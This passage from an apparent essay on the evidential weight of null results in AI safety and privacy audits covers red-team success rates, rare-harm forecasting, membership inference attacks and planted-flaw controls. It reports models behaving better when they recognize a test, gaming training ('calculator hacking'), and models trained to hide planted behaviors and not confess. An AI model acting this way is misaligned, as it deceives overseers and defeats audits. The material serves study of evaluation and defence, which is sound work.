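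Human red teams don't work through a fixed list. An expert tries something, studies the refusal, and chooses the next attempt accordingly. Kaur extends the framework to such adaptive campaigns by replacing the two harm rates with two success rates: $q_1$, how often the whole procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and $q_0$, how often it does so from an acceptable one. A failed campaign then carries

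$$\kappa = \left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right| \text{ bits},$$

where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

Kaur illustrates the formula with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, values that no published procedure is known to have. The ratio is then 1/9, and one failed campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence. A fixed benchmark at harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match it. If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are both 0.9, a failed campaign provides no evidence, because it was equally unlikely against either kind of model. Red teams usually publish attack success rates, which give only one of the two numbers.

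Each trial is a whole campaign. If the expert sends a hundred probes, each chosen in light of the previous answers, she has run one trial, because $q_1$ already describes the chance that all hundred together succeed. Counting the probes separately would turn 3.17 bits into 317, and Kaur thinks this miscount is the most likely way for an evaluator to abuse the framework in her own favor. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

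The auditor also has to estimate both rates. She can estimate $q_1$ by running the same procedure on a positive control, a model with a known flaw, but laboratories almost never publish the result. The other rate is harder to estimate because someone has to know that a model is acceptable before measuring how often the procedure succeeds against it. If the audited model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the rate measured on the control will be too high for the audited model, and the null result will be weaker evidence than the formula indicates.

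### A stronger attacker is a different procedure

The main objection is that all these numbers apply only to repeated runs of the auditor's own procedure. If she ran her attack $A$ a million times without success, she could bound its success rate at three in a million, but a stronger attack $B$ might still work every time.

A small change in procedure can produce a very different rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful requests without attempting a jailbreak. Rewording one request to the model Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

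Which of two attacks is stronger can depend on how many attempts the attacker makes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared a trained attack model with a crude method that randomly changes letters and capitals. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained attacker did better on the first attempt, but the crude method had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the crude method had succeeded on 93% of the test requests and the trained attacker on 75%. An auditor who chose between them by first-attempt score would have chosen the attack that was weaker over many attempts.

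A defender of the statistical view can reply that the hypotheses may be about the stronger attack $B$, so the failure of a weaker attack $A$ can be good evidence about $B$. Let $H_1$ be "attack $B$ can break this model", and suppose we know from experience that a campaign of type $A$ succeeds against 90% of the models that $B$ can break and against none of the others. Then one failed campaign of type $A$ multiplies the odds that $B$ would succeed by 0.1. An auditor who started from even odds should now give $B$ a 9% chance of success.

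But repeating $A$ may add no evidence. If $A$ fails on the remaining 10% of models because they are immune to it, it will fail on them every time. Any number of failed campaigns would then leave the odds multiplied by 0.1, whereas the formula for independent trials would give 0.00001 after five. To lower the odds further, the auditor needs a different attack that works on some of the immune models. Measuring the 90% figure also requires $B$, or at least a collection of models that $B$ has broken, so nobody can measure it for an attack that doesn't exist yet.

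Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, prove a bound that does cover adaptive behavior, on an explicit condition. The bound applies to tests of whether an AI agent could finish a dangerous task with several milestones, such as setting up its own infrastructure. The auditor starts the agent at each milestone in turn and records whether it gets past. If the agent fails ten times at each of four milestones, the results are still consistent, at 97.5% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 8.8% at every milestone, or about 6 in 100,000 for passing all four in a row.

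How reassuring that is depends on whether the agent loses its progress when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the start, the forty failures support a completion risk below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones. If it keeps its progress, the limit is 10 attempts. Readers can therefore infer little about the risk from the forty failures unless they also know the reset rule.

The bound holds even for an agent that remembers, adapts or gets help from a user, as long as its chance of passing the next milestone never exceeds the audited rate, whatever has happened so far. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this condition the transport assumption and state that the audit doesn't test it. The bound doesn't cover a stronger attacker, meaning one whose chance exceeds the audited rate at some milestone.

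### The limits Kaur states

Kaur claims no new mathematics, and traces the zero-failure bound to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. Kaur contributes a way to work out, before a test, what a laboratory could claim from a clean result. Kaur says the broad conclusion, that existing suites are adequate at harm rates around 1% and inadequate around 0.01%, holds under reasonable changes in the assumptions, but doesn't say the same of the exact percentages.

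The test prompts may also differ from those the deployed model will receive. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, and adversarial prompts are supposed to look different from those. Kaur did not compare the benchmarks with real attack traffic because Kaur knew of no large public collection of it.

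Finally, the limit on rare harms assumes that the auditor counts roughly independent trials, so the number she needs grows like $1/p$. Kaur says that a way of eliciting rare harms with fewer trials would change this limit.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

An auditor who has the model's weights can use such a method for one kind of rare failure. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply on the thousandth try. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several models without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in a single try, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them in 10,000 tries at each.

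To avoid drawing thousands of answers, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from it, and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. A harmful answer that the unsafe version gives a thousand times as often as the original therefore counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000, where direct sampling would usually have found no harmful answers.

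The method's estimate will probably be too low if the original model has a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives, because a finite sample is likely to miss it. The method also depends on an AI judge recognizing harm, and each estimate applies to only one exact wording of a request.

An auditor without the weights can extrapolate from the attempts she has made. Feng and colleagues assume that the success probabilities of an attack on different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken then shrinks as a power of the number of attempts:

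$$1 - \text{ASR}(N) \approx \big(1 - \text{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where ASR is the share broken and $\alpha$ comes from the fitted curve. If 30% of requests survive 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, about 12% should survive 1,000. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points, largely because it treats a request that survived 100 attempts as unbreakable.

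The formula rests on the opposite assumption, that every request breaks eventually. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied it to another attack and found that the Beta curve didn't fit. Some requests broke on nearly every attempt, others rarely, and many never did in 100 attempts, so the researchers had to add a separate group with a success probability of zero. A hundred attempts can't show whether the requests in that group are unbreakable. Even a perfect fit would apply only to the attacker, model and judge used in the test.

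Deployment adds new prompts as well as more attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how risky the worst prompt in a large deployment will be, using a small test set in which nothing went wrong. For each test prompt, they measure the probability $p$ that the model produces the bad output and convert it into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each is, fit a straight line, and extend it. A test of 1,000 prompts shows roughly how risky the worst prompt in a thousand is, and the extended line gives a rough estimate for the worst in 100,000.

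They tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast results for as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A developer can use a forecast this rough to conclude that harmful responses are likely at scale, but not to rule them out.

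The method also assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that a shared source isn't enough if the dangerous prompts are of a rare kind. In the paper's main language-model experiment, 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimized attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, so the line described only the milder prompts, but a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

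The same thing can happen without anyone arranging it. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Their remedy is to retrain the model so that its riskiest scores fall on the line. On the toxic prompts, a version of this retraining that barely changed the model cut the squared forecast error to about a third. They changed the model rather than the forecaster because no method that uses only common prompts can succeed if a model's scores on those prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones. This is the same objection as the one about stronger attackers, applied to ordinary sampling.

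OpenAI has checked forecasts against real deployments. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an older ChatGPT model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehavior by GPT-5.4 before looking at the production figures.

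Predictions for this and two earlier models generally came within a factor of two to five of the real rates, which is much better than extrapolating to unseen extremes. The simulation had less of an advantage over simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, it was closer than that assumption on 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average, although it did better where rates had changed by at least half. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training process, where the predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which OpenAI may be able to fix. Even a better simulation would only replay what past users typed, so it would not test new attacks.

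## Did the audit find the strongest attack it could have run?

The approximation theorems assume that the auditor has found the best network in her class. Training gets close to it on many everyday tasks, but on at least one simple problem it fails completely.

### A secret hidden in 50 bits

Suppose a model releases 50 bits about each person that look like independent coin flips. A hidden subset of 25 of these bits determines the person's secret, which is 1 if the subset contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. This function is called a parity. An attacker who knows the subset can compute every secret, but one who sees only 24 of the 25 bits learns nothing about the secret, as with the toy generator earlier.

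The auditor's class of networks includes a perfect attack. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) explain in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that 26 neurons are enough, one more than the number of bits in the subset. The network counts the ones in the subset. Each neuron can add one bend to a line, so together the neurons can produce a zigzag that is low at even counts and high at odd ones.

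Finding the subset doesn't take much data either. Let $v_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't. Each person whose secret $y$ the auditor knows gives her one equation,

$$v_1x_1 + v_2x_2 + \dots + v_{50}x_{50} = y \pmod 2,$$

where "mod 2" means that only odd or even matters. Here is a version with three bits. Three people have the bits 101, 011 and 111, and their secrets are 1, 1 and 0. The equations are $v_1 + v_3 = 1$, $v_2 + v_3 = 1$ and $v_1 + v_2 + v_3 = 0$. Subtracting the first from the third gives $v_2 = 1$, so $v_3 = 0$ and $v_1 = 1$, and the secret is the parity of the first two bits. The general procedure is Gaussian elimination. For 50 bits, 60 random examples pin down the subset with probability above 99.9%, and a laptop solves the equations almost instantly.

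A neural network instead starts from random weights, and gradient training repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the average loss. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained two-layer networks on random parities, using ten times as many hidden neurons as input bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as they added bits. At around 30 bits, the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time. At 50 bits, an auditor who trained her network in the usual way would almost certainly report a null result for a model that leaks everyone's secret.

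### Why training makes no progress

With squared loss, the gradient for one weight is the average of $(p(x) - h(x))\,g(x)$, where $p$ is the network's answer, $h$ is the true parity, and $g$ measures how the answer changes with that weight. The hidden subset affects this gradient only through the average of $h(x)g(x)$, which is the correlation between $h$ and $g$.

Any two different parities have zero correlation with each other. They behave like perpendicular axes, and $g$ has only a limited length to divide among them: the squares of its correlations with all $2^{50}$ parities add up to at most the average of $g^2$. For a randomly chosen parity, the squared correlation is therefore at most $1/2^{50}$ of that on average. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this in the general form

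$$\text{variance of the gradient} \le \frac{G^2}{2^d},$$

where $d$ is the number of bits, $G$ bounds the size of $g$ over all the weights, and the variance is over the choice of parity. At 50 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically one 34-millionth of $G$. An average over $n$ examples has a random error of roughly $G/\sqrt{n}$, so the auditor would need about $10^{15}$ examples before the signal stood out. The bound holds for any architecture, so a bigger network has the same problem.

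Parities have long been hard for neural networks to learn. According to *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), they were a central topic in Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book on perceptrons, which helped make researchers skeptical of neural networks in the 1970s. In 1998, Michael Kearns gave a general explanation by proving that no efficient learner can learn parities if it never sees single examples and can only ask for averages over the data, each with a small error. His result covers gradient training with approximate gradients, because a gradient is an average, but not Gaussian elimination, which treats each example as an exact constraint.

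That advantage disappears if some of the known secrets are wrong, since a few false equations can make the whole solution wrong. For noisy parities, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cites an algorithm that is faster than exponential but still not efficient, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that the problem is hard. With hundreds of bits, the auditor's network would do equally badly on the noisy and noise-free leaks, even though basic linear algebra is enough to exploit the noise-free one and the noisy one may be safe against every efficient attacker.

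Kearns's theorem proves that every such learner fails on some parity, but Shoshani and Shamir point out that it doesn't explain why training also fails on one particular parity, such as that of all the bits. They prove that standard two-layer networks trained with a slightly noisy form of gradient descent do fail on a particular parity, unless the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the subset. With realistic settings, the proof only covers subsets of hundreds of bits, so for 50 bits the evidence is still the experiment and the variance bound. They also note that other researchers have designed unusual networks in which gradient training carries out Gaussian elimination, so the failure depends partly on using the usual networks and starting weights.

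### Restarts and flat curves

An auditor who suspects that her training got stuck will usually restart it from other random weights, as Diaz and colleagues did more than 500 times. This helps if the problem is a bad local minimum, a setting that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, simplified relatives of neural networks that can also represent parities. It proves that, under a condition on the weights, these networks have no bad local minima, yet parities remain hard for gradient training. It suggests that the difficulty comes from points where the loss is almost flat in every direction, and for parities the flatness increases with the number of bits. Five hundred restarts could therefore all get stuck on the same kind of plateau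 and give similar results even if a stronger attack exists.

An attack model can also still be improving when its training curve is flat. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parities of 3 bits out of 50. There are 19,600 subsets of 3 bits, compared with about 126 trillion subsets of 25. Various networks learned these small parities, but most stayed near chance for a long time and then improved abruptly. The paper also proves that an idealized network's error stays at 49% or more for nearly all the time before training succeeds. The weights were improving throughout, but the loss and accuracy curves didn't show it. An auditor who stopped training during such a plateau would report a null result, even though more training would soon have revealed the leak.

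Real leaks rarely take the form of parities, and networks learn most practical tasks well. A failed training run also predicts that other attackers who rely on gradient training will fail. But the auditor usually wants to rule out attackers with better methods too, and for that she has to know how far her own search fell short.

### Better attacks on the same models

Researchers have often run both weak and strong membership inference attacks on the same model. For example, *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports attacks on GPT-2 after fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best earlier attack identified 17.5% of the training passages, and the paper's new attack identified 66.3%. The new attack checks whether the right word still has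 a raised probability in places where the model predicts the wrong one. This takes two runs of a model per passage and no training. An auditor using the earlier attack would have had enough compute to run the stronger one, but hadn't thought of it.

*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (Liu, Boglioni and colleagues, 2025) improved a method for testing differential privacy in a single training run. The gain was smaller, though still large in places. The auditor adds a random half of a set of known records, called canaries, to the training data and later guesses which ones she included. More accurate guesses let her set a higher lower bound on epsilon.

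The standard attack classifies the canaries with the lowest loss as training data. But some images are easy and have a low loss even if the model never saw them. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second network on held-out images to predict the score the model should give each image, and looked for canaries that scored much better than predicted.

Liu and colleagues compared the attacks in seven settings with two scoring procedures. In the best case, the measured limit rose from 0.086 with the old attack to 0.246 with the new one. With 47,500 training images, the better of the two procedures gave 0.208 with the old attack and 0.253 with the new one. The new attack did slightly worse in three of the fourteen comparisons. Following earlier work, they tried many numbers of guesses and kept the highest limit, which makes all these values somewhat optimistic, but they treated both attacks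 the same way.

The ranking of attacks can depend on the budget. Hayes and colleagues compared their main attack on language models, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), with RMIA, which was designed for small budgets. When each attack used 4 reference models, RMIA had the higher AUC (0.643 against 0.594), but with 64, LiRA did (0.678 against 0.658). RMIA had leveled off while LiRA was still improving, so an auditor who had tried only RMIA would have mistaken its plateau for the limit for any attack.

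Within LiRA, replacing the model's loss with its raw output scores made an even bigger difference, cutting the AUC from 0.678 to 0.576 on the same model and data. Neither change involves an attacker with more capacity or access.

### Average records and exposed records

An attack that does badly on average may still do serious harm to a few people, like the 80 in the earlier example whose records the model had memorized. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They first ran LiRA in the usual way, with 64 reference models, and it identified 4% of the training images at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

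They then used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the images, to measure how reliably LiRA could recognize each image. The detection rate for the most exposed image was 99.9% at the same false-alarm rate. The most exposed images were mislabeled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land.

Most audits can't train 20,000 models. Aerni and colleagues got nearly the same result with 64 models by giving 500 images random wrong labels and attacking only those. Even the 500 most exposed natural images would have given a much lower figure, 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few.

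They used this method to re-test five privacy defenses that come with no proof, adapting the attack where a defense had disabled the standard one. A defense called HAMP scrambles the model's confidence values, which LiRA relies on, and LiRA found only 2.1% of members. An attack that ignores confidence found almost three times as many by checking whether the model correctly labels 18 shifted and flipped copies of an image. Another defense, which trains the final model only on synthetic images, looked the most private of the five on ordinary records, but on mislabeled ones the attack found 72.2%, the second-worst result.

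Aerni and colleagues tried to build a stronger attack on that defense and failed, so 72.2% is only the result of the strongest attack they found. The method that came out best was differentially private training with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless. They knew of no attack adapted to it that beat LiRA in this setting, so its low score may reflect real protection or may mean that nobody has yet found the right attack.

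Finding members is also a different task from getting a model to recite its training data. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were. But Hayes and colleagues calculated that even the easiest of these to extract would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. *Leak It* (2026) reports the opposite in other language models, where membership tests did no better than a baseline that didn't use the model, but some documents, especially computer code, came out word for word. An auditor who ran only membership tests would have missed them.

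### Positive controls

An auditor can measure how well her search works by running it on a positive control, a model in which she has planted a violation. Suppose she has found no sign that a hospital's language model reveals patient records. She invents 20 patients and trains 20 copies of the model, each with one invented record repeated often enough that a suitable question brings it out once in 100 tries. Because she knows the records, she can check directly that each copy leaks its record at that rate.

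She then mixes these copies with some clean ones and gives them to a colleague who doesn't know which are which. The colleague repeats the audit of the real model, with the same tools, number of attempts and stopping rule. If he finds 18 of the 20 leaks, the detection rate is 90%. The clean copies show how often he reports a leak that isn't there. The report on the hospital's model should state that the audit found no leak, and that the same audit found 18 of 20 planted leaks of a stated size.

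The size of the leak matters here, just as the harm rate did for test prompts. Asking 500 well-aimed questions will almost always reveal a one-in-100 leak but will usually miss a one-in-10,000 leak. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the leak's size is reported with it.

Twenty controls also give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. With 18 successes out of 20, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. Starting from even odds, and with no false alarms, the chance of such a leak after a null result would be 9% if the true detection rate were the measured 90%, but 24% if it were 68%.

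Aerni and colleagues' mislabeled images are also positive controls, but the right kind of control depends on the defense. One of their defenses learns mainly from images without labels, so a wrong label has little effect on it. When the attacker could only query the finished model, mislabeled images were slightly harder to detect than ordinary ones, while unusual images from another collection were much easier to detect. An auditor who had planted only mislabeled images would have concluded that the defense worked.

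*AuditBench* (2026) has the largest collection of controls among recent exercises on hidden behavior in language models. It contains 56 models with planted behaviors, many of them also trained not to confess. An AI agent investigates each model with a choice of tools. The agent did best with tools that have other models write varied prompts for the target. Some tools that worked well alone didn't improve the agent's results, so an audit's detection rate can't be inferred from that of its tools.

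An attempt to plant a behavior in a model can fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set two conditions in advance that 13 of these models had to meet before they were used. Each model had to show its planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behavior more often than the comparison model, Qwen3-14B, by a margin whose confidence interval had a lower end of at least 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 models met both conditions.

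Their auditing method, which fine-tunes a small part of the model to bring out hidden behavior, then worked on all 7. That is a 100% detection rate, but with only 7 cases the true rate could be as low as 65%, at 95% confidence. If they had skipped the check and the method had found nothing in the other six, they would have reported 54%, and much of the apparent failure would have come from controls that had little hidden behavior to find.

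### From planted flaws to natural ones

A high detection rate on planted flaws is good evidence about natural flaws only if the two are about equally hard to find. *AuditBench* gives a reason to doubt that they are. Models that learned their hidden behavior from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confession made models even harder to audit. If the detection rate depends this much on how a behavior was planted, there is no obvious reason to expect a similar rate for behavior that arose by accident in ordinary training.

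Whoever designs a control also has to think of the flaw it should test for. SELENA, one of the defenses that Aerni and colleagues tested, trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then teaches a final model about each record using only the models that never saw that record. Its designers proved that this leaks nothing about a record if the attacker asks about that record alone and no other record affects the answer. But a wrong label can also leak through a near-duplicate image. The detection rate was 13.8% for mislabeled images alone and 52.7% for mislabeled images with a duplicate. SELENA's designers had thought such pairs unlikely in practice, but Aerni and colleagues found examples in CIFAR-10.

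Planting too many flaws can make each one harder to find. If an auditor adds hundreds of pictures of boats on land, the model learns that boats can be on land, and no single picture stands out.

Researchers can sometimes check that planted flaws are a good substitute for natural ones. Aerni and colleagues could do this for the undefended CIFAR-10 model because they had results from 20,000 trained models. Their planted flaws, mislabeled images, gave nearly the same detection curve as the most exposed natural image. Nobody has a comparable check for hidden goals or dangerous behavior in a large language model. In those audits, a low detection rate on planted flaws is still good reason to distrust a null result, but a high rate is much weaker evidence that the result is right.

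### What would settle it

The best evidence would be a proof that no attack can do much better than the one the auditor ran. In *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026) give a result close to this for a simple task. A data holder has $n$ records, each a list of $d$ numbers drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and publishes an estimate of the average list. To test a record, the attacker multiplies each of its deviations from the true average by the published estimate's corresponding deviation and adds up the products.

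This score averages 0 for someone outside the dataset, with a standard deviation of about $\alpha\sqrt{d}$, where $\alpha$ is the typical error in each published number. It averages about $d/n$ for a member, because including the member's record shifts the estimate towards it. With $n = 1{,}000$ records of $d = 100{,}000$ numbers each, publishing the exact sample average gives $\alpha \approx 0.032$. Members then score about 100, while non-members average 0 with a standard deviation of about 10. If the data holder adds enough noise to raise $\alpha$ to 1, the standard deviation rises to about 316 and the attack can no longer reliably pick out a member.

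The crossover is at $\alpha \approx \sqrt{d}/n$, or 0.32 here. Gaucher and colleagues prove that when there are more numbers per record than records, the attack succeeds against any method much more accurate than this. A known differentially private method achieves roughly this accuracy, so for this task no attack can succeed against every method at a much lower accuracy. An inaccurate method isn't necessarily safe, though, since one that adds heavy noise and then publishes a patient's name would still leak.

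For most audits nobody has such a proof, so the auditor has to compare different searches. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* for seven membership attacks on image and tabular data. They ran the same attack several times with different random seeds and compared the lists of members it found. They measured overlap as the number of members on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For every attack that involved randomness, the average overlap was below 0.4 at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Lists from different attacks also overlapped little, and combining the attacks raised the detection rate on CIFAR-10 fivefold at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

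Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals they haven't caught, and an auditor can use it to estimate how many detectable members both attacks missed. If two attacks each find 100 members and share 57 (an overlap of 0.4), the estimated number of detectable members is $100 \times 100 / 57$, or about 175, compared with the 143 they found together. The estimate assumes that the attacks miss members independently, so it will be too low if they tend to miss the same ones. It also excludes members that neither attack could ever find.

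When two searches work alike, their agreement is little evidence that they found the strongest attack. The simplest attack that Wang and colleagues tested compares each record's loss with a fixed cutoff. It involves no randomness, so repeating it gives the same results and doesn't reveal what it misses. Two gradient-trained networks will also both make the 50-bit secret look safe. In that case, the auditor would learn something from a second search only if it worked differently, as Gaussian elimination does.

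She can also increase her effort and see whether the results level off, as Hayes and colleagues did with reference models. A plateau is more convincing if unrelated attacks level off at about the same place, but LiRA and RMIA did not. If her attack has found nothing, she should run the same series on positive controls with planted leaks. Suppose the audit finds none of these leaks after 1,000 training steps and nearly all of them after 50,000. Finding nothing on the real model after 10,000 steps would then be no reason for confidence, but finding nothing after 200,000 would be fairly good evidence against a leak of the planted kind and size.

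## Can a somewhat larger adversary succeed where a smaller one failed?

Suppose the auditor has found the best attack that her network or computer allows, and it achieves almost nothing. Her result then covers every adversary up to that size, but not an attacker with ten or a thousand times the capacity. Could that larger attacker still do well?

### A generator with a 40-bit seed

A somewhat larger adversary could succeed where a smaller one failed. Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a 40-bit seed into 1,000 bits, and no attack on it is better than trying seeds. To distinguish its output from a truly random string, an adversary runs the generator on as many seeds as her compute allows and answers "generator" only if one of the outputs matches the string she received. A truly random string almost never matches, so her advantage is the fraction of seeds she has tried.

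| Seeds tried | Advantage |
|---|---|
| $2^{20}$ | 0.000001 |
| $2^{30}$ | 0.001 |
| $2^{35}$ | 0.03 |
| $2^{39}$ | 0.5 |
| $2^{40}$ | almost 1 |

At a million seeds per second, one computer needs about 18 minutes to try $2^{30}$ seeds and 13 days to try $2^{40}$. An auditor who stopped after 18 minutes and compared her list with 100 of the generator's outputs would find no match 91% of the time. She would also find no match if the generator had a 256-bit seed, which has too many possible values for anyone to search.

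A more patient auditor might anticipate the danger. With 5,000 outputs she would expect about five matches, and she could extrapolate from there because the advantage doubles whenever the number of seeds doubles. Other leaks don't give even that weak signal. In the 50-bit parity example, an attacker's advantage is exactly zero after seeing 24 of the 25 relevant bits and 1 after seeing all 25.

The seed example assumes that there is no shortcut. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved that thresholds exist without any such assumption. They measure an adversary by the size of its circuit, roughly the number of elementary logical operations it performs. Let each record be $n$ bits long, and let a function $g$ determine its secret, $+1$ or $-1$. For every size $s$ of at least $n$, there is a $g$ that no circuit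 of size $s$ can predict with a correlation above 0.1, although a moderately larger circuit computes it perfectly. (For a balanced secret, an attacker's correlation with the secret is her advantage.)

In the proof, $g$ is a random polynomial from a family with somewhat more than $s$ coefficients. On any set of records no larger than the number of coefficients, the secrets are independent, uniformly random bits. Any fixed circuit therefore has a tiny chance of predicting them well, and the sum of these chances over all circuits of size $s$ is still small. An attacker with room to store the coefficients can compute the secrets by evaluating the polynomial.

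So whatever size of adversary the auditor chooses to test, some leak would escape it and be fully open to a somewhat larger one.

### A limit on the number of jumps

There is also a good argument for stability. Under the squared loss from the approximation theorems, a perfect attack has loss 0 and blind guessing has loss 1. A larger network can copy a smaller one and leave its extra neurons idle, so the best loss never rises with size, and it can't fall below 0. So if an auditor works through a list of increasing sizes, at most 100 of the steps can lower the best loss by 0.01 or more. The same limit applies to increases in the best advantage, which never falls and can't exceed 1.

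Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, used this argument to prove something about fairness. Suppose a network predicts how likely each borrower is to repay a loan. Its predictions are multicalibrated if they are right on average within every sizable group that a given class of tests can pick out. A test $c$ may look at the borrower's details $x$ and at the prediction $f(x)$, and it returns a number between $-1$ and 1. If $y$ is 1 for borrowers who repay and 0 for the others, the requirement is

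$$\big|E[c(x, f(x))\,(y - f(x))]\big| \le \gamma \quad \text{for every test } c \text{ in the class.}$$

A test that violates the inequality has found people whom the network systematically misjudges.

Developers usually minimize only the average loss, which doesn't guarantee multicalibration for simple models such as logistic regression. Błasiok and colleagues proved that minimizing the loss over networks of $n$ nodes does guarantee multicalibration against tests of $k$ nodes, except at a limited number of sizes $n$.

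The proof turns a successful test into a better predictor. Suppose a test $c$ finds an average error of $\beta$. Add $\beta c$ to the network's prediction, and cut off anything outside the range from 0 to 1. Expanding the square gives

$$\text{new loss} \;\le\; \text{old loss} - 2\beta^2 + \beta^2 E[c^2] \;\le\; \text{old loss} - \beta^2.$$

The corrected predictor is a network with $n + k + 2$ nodes. Suppose the original network's loss was within $\varepsilon$ of the best for its size, and the best loss at $n + k + 2$ nodes is at most $\alpha$ lower than the best at the original size. Then the correction can't have reduced the loss by more than $\alpha + \varepsilon$, so $\beta$ is at most $\sqrt{\alpha + \varepsilon}$.

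A size is unlucky if adding $k + 2$ nodes would lower the best loss by more than $\alpha$. In any sequence of sizes spaced $k + 2$ apart, at most $1/\alpha$ are unlucky, because the loss can fall by at most 1 in total. The sizes split into $k + 2$ such sequences, so at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ sizes are unlucky.

For tests of 998 nodes and $\alpha = 0.01$, this comes to 100,000 unlucky sizes. A developer who picks a size at random between one and a billion nodes has at most a 0.01% chance of hitting one. She can also avoid them completely by minimizing the loss plus a small penalty for each node, because at the minimum, adding a few more nodes can't reduce the loss by more than it increases the penalty.

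Błasiok and colleagues showed that the limit can't be much lower for a related class of predictors, which may read only a fixed number of the input's bits. Suppose the outcome is the majority vote of 101 bits. Any predictor that reads 100 or fewer of them makes errors that have a correlation of more than 0.03 with a bit it didn't read. A test that reads one bit therefore succeeds at all 101 sizes, from 0 to 100 bits, compared with the theorem's limit of 1,000 unlucky sizes.

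The same counting argument applies to attacks on privacy. Suppose an auditor picks the size of her attack network at random, up to a billion nodes, and trains it perfectly. With 99.99% probability, an attacker with 1,000 more nodes can't lower the loss by more than 0.01. Even with this guarantee, a loss 0.01 below that of blind guessing could give the attacker an advantage of 0.1. Attackers also seldom have only 1,000 more nodes than the auditor, and are more likely to have ten times as many.

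### A simple stand-in for every secret

Trevisan and colleagues' main theorem, the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, applies a similar count more generally. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that record $x$ has the secret $+1$. For every $g$, size $s$ and advantage $\varepsilon$, there is a circuit $h$, called a simulator, whose size is at most about $s/\varepsilon^2$, however hard $g$ is to compute. No distinguisher of size $s$ can tell records with secrets drawn from $g$ from records with secrets drawn from $h$ with an advantage above $\varepsilon$. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) proves a stronger version that also covers secrets several bits long.

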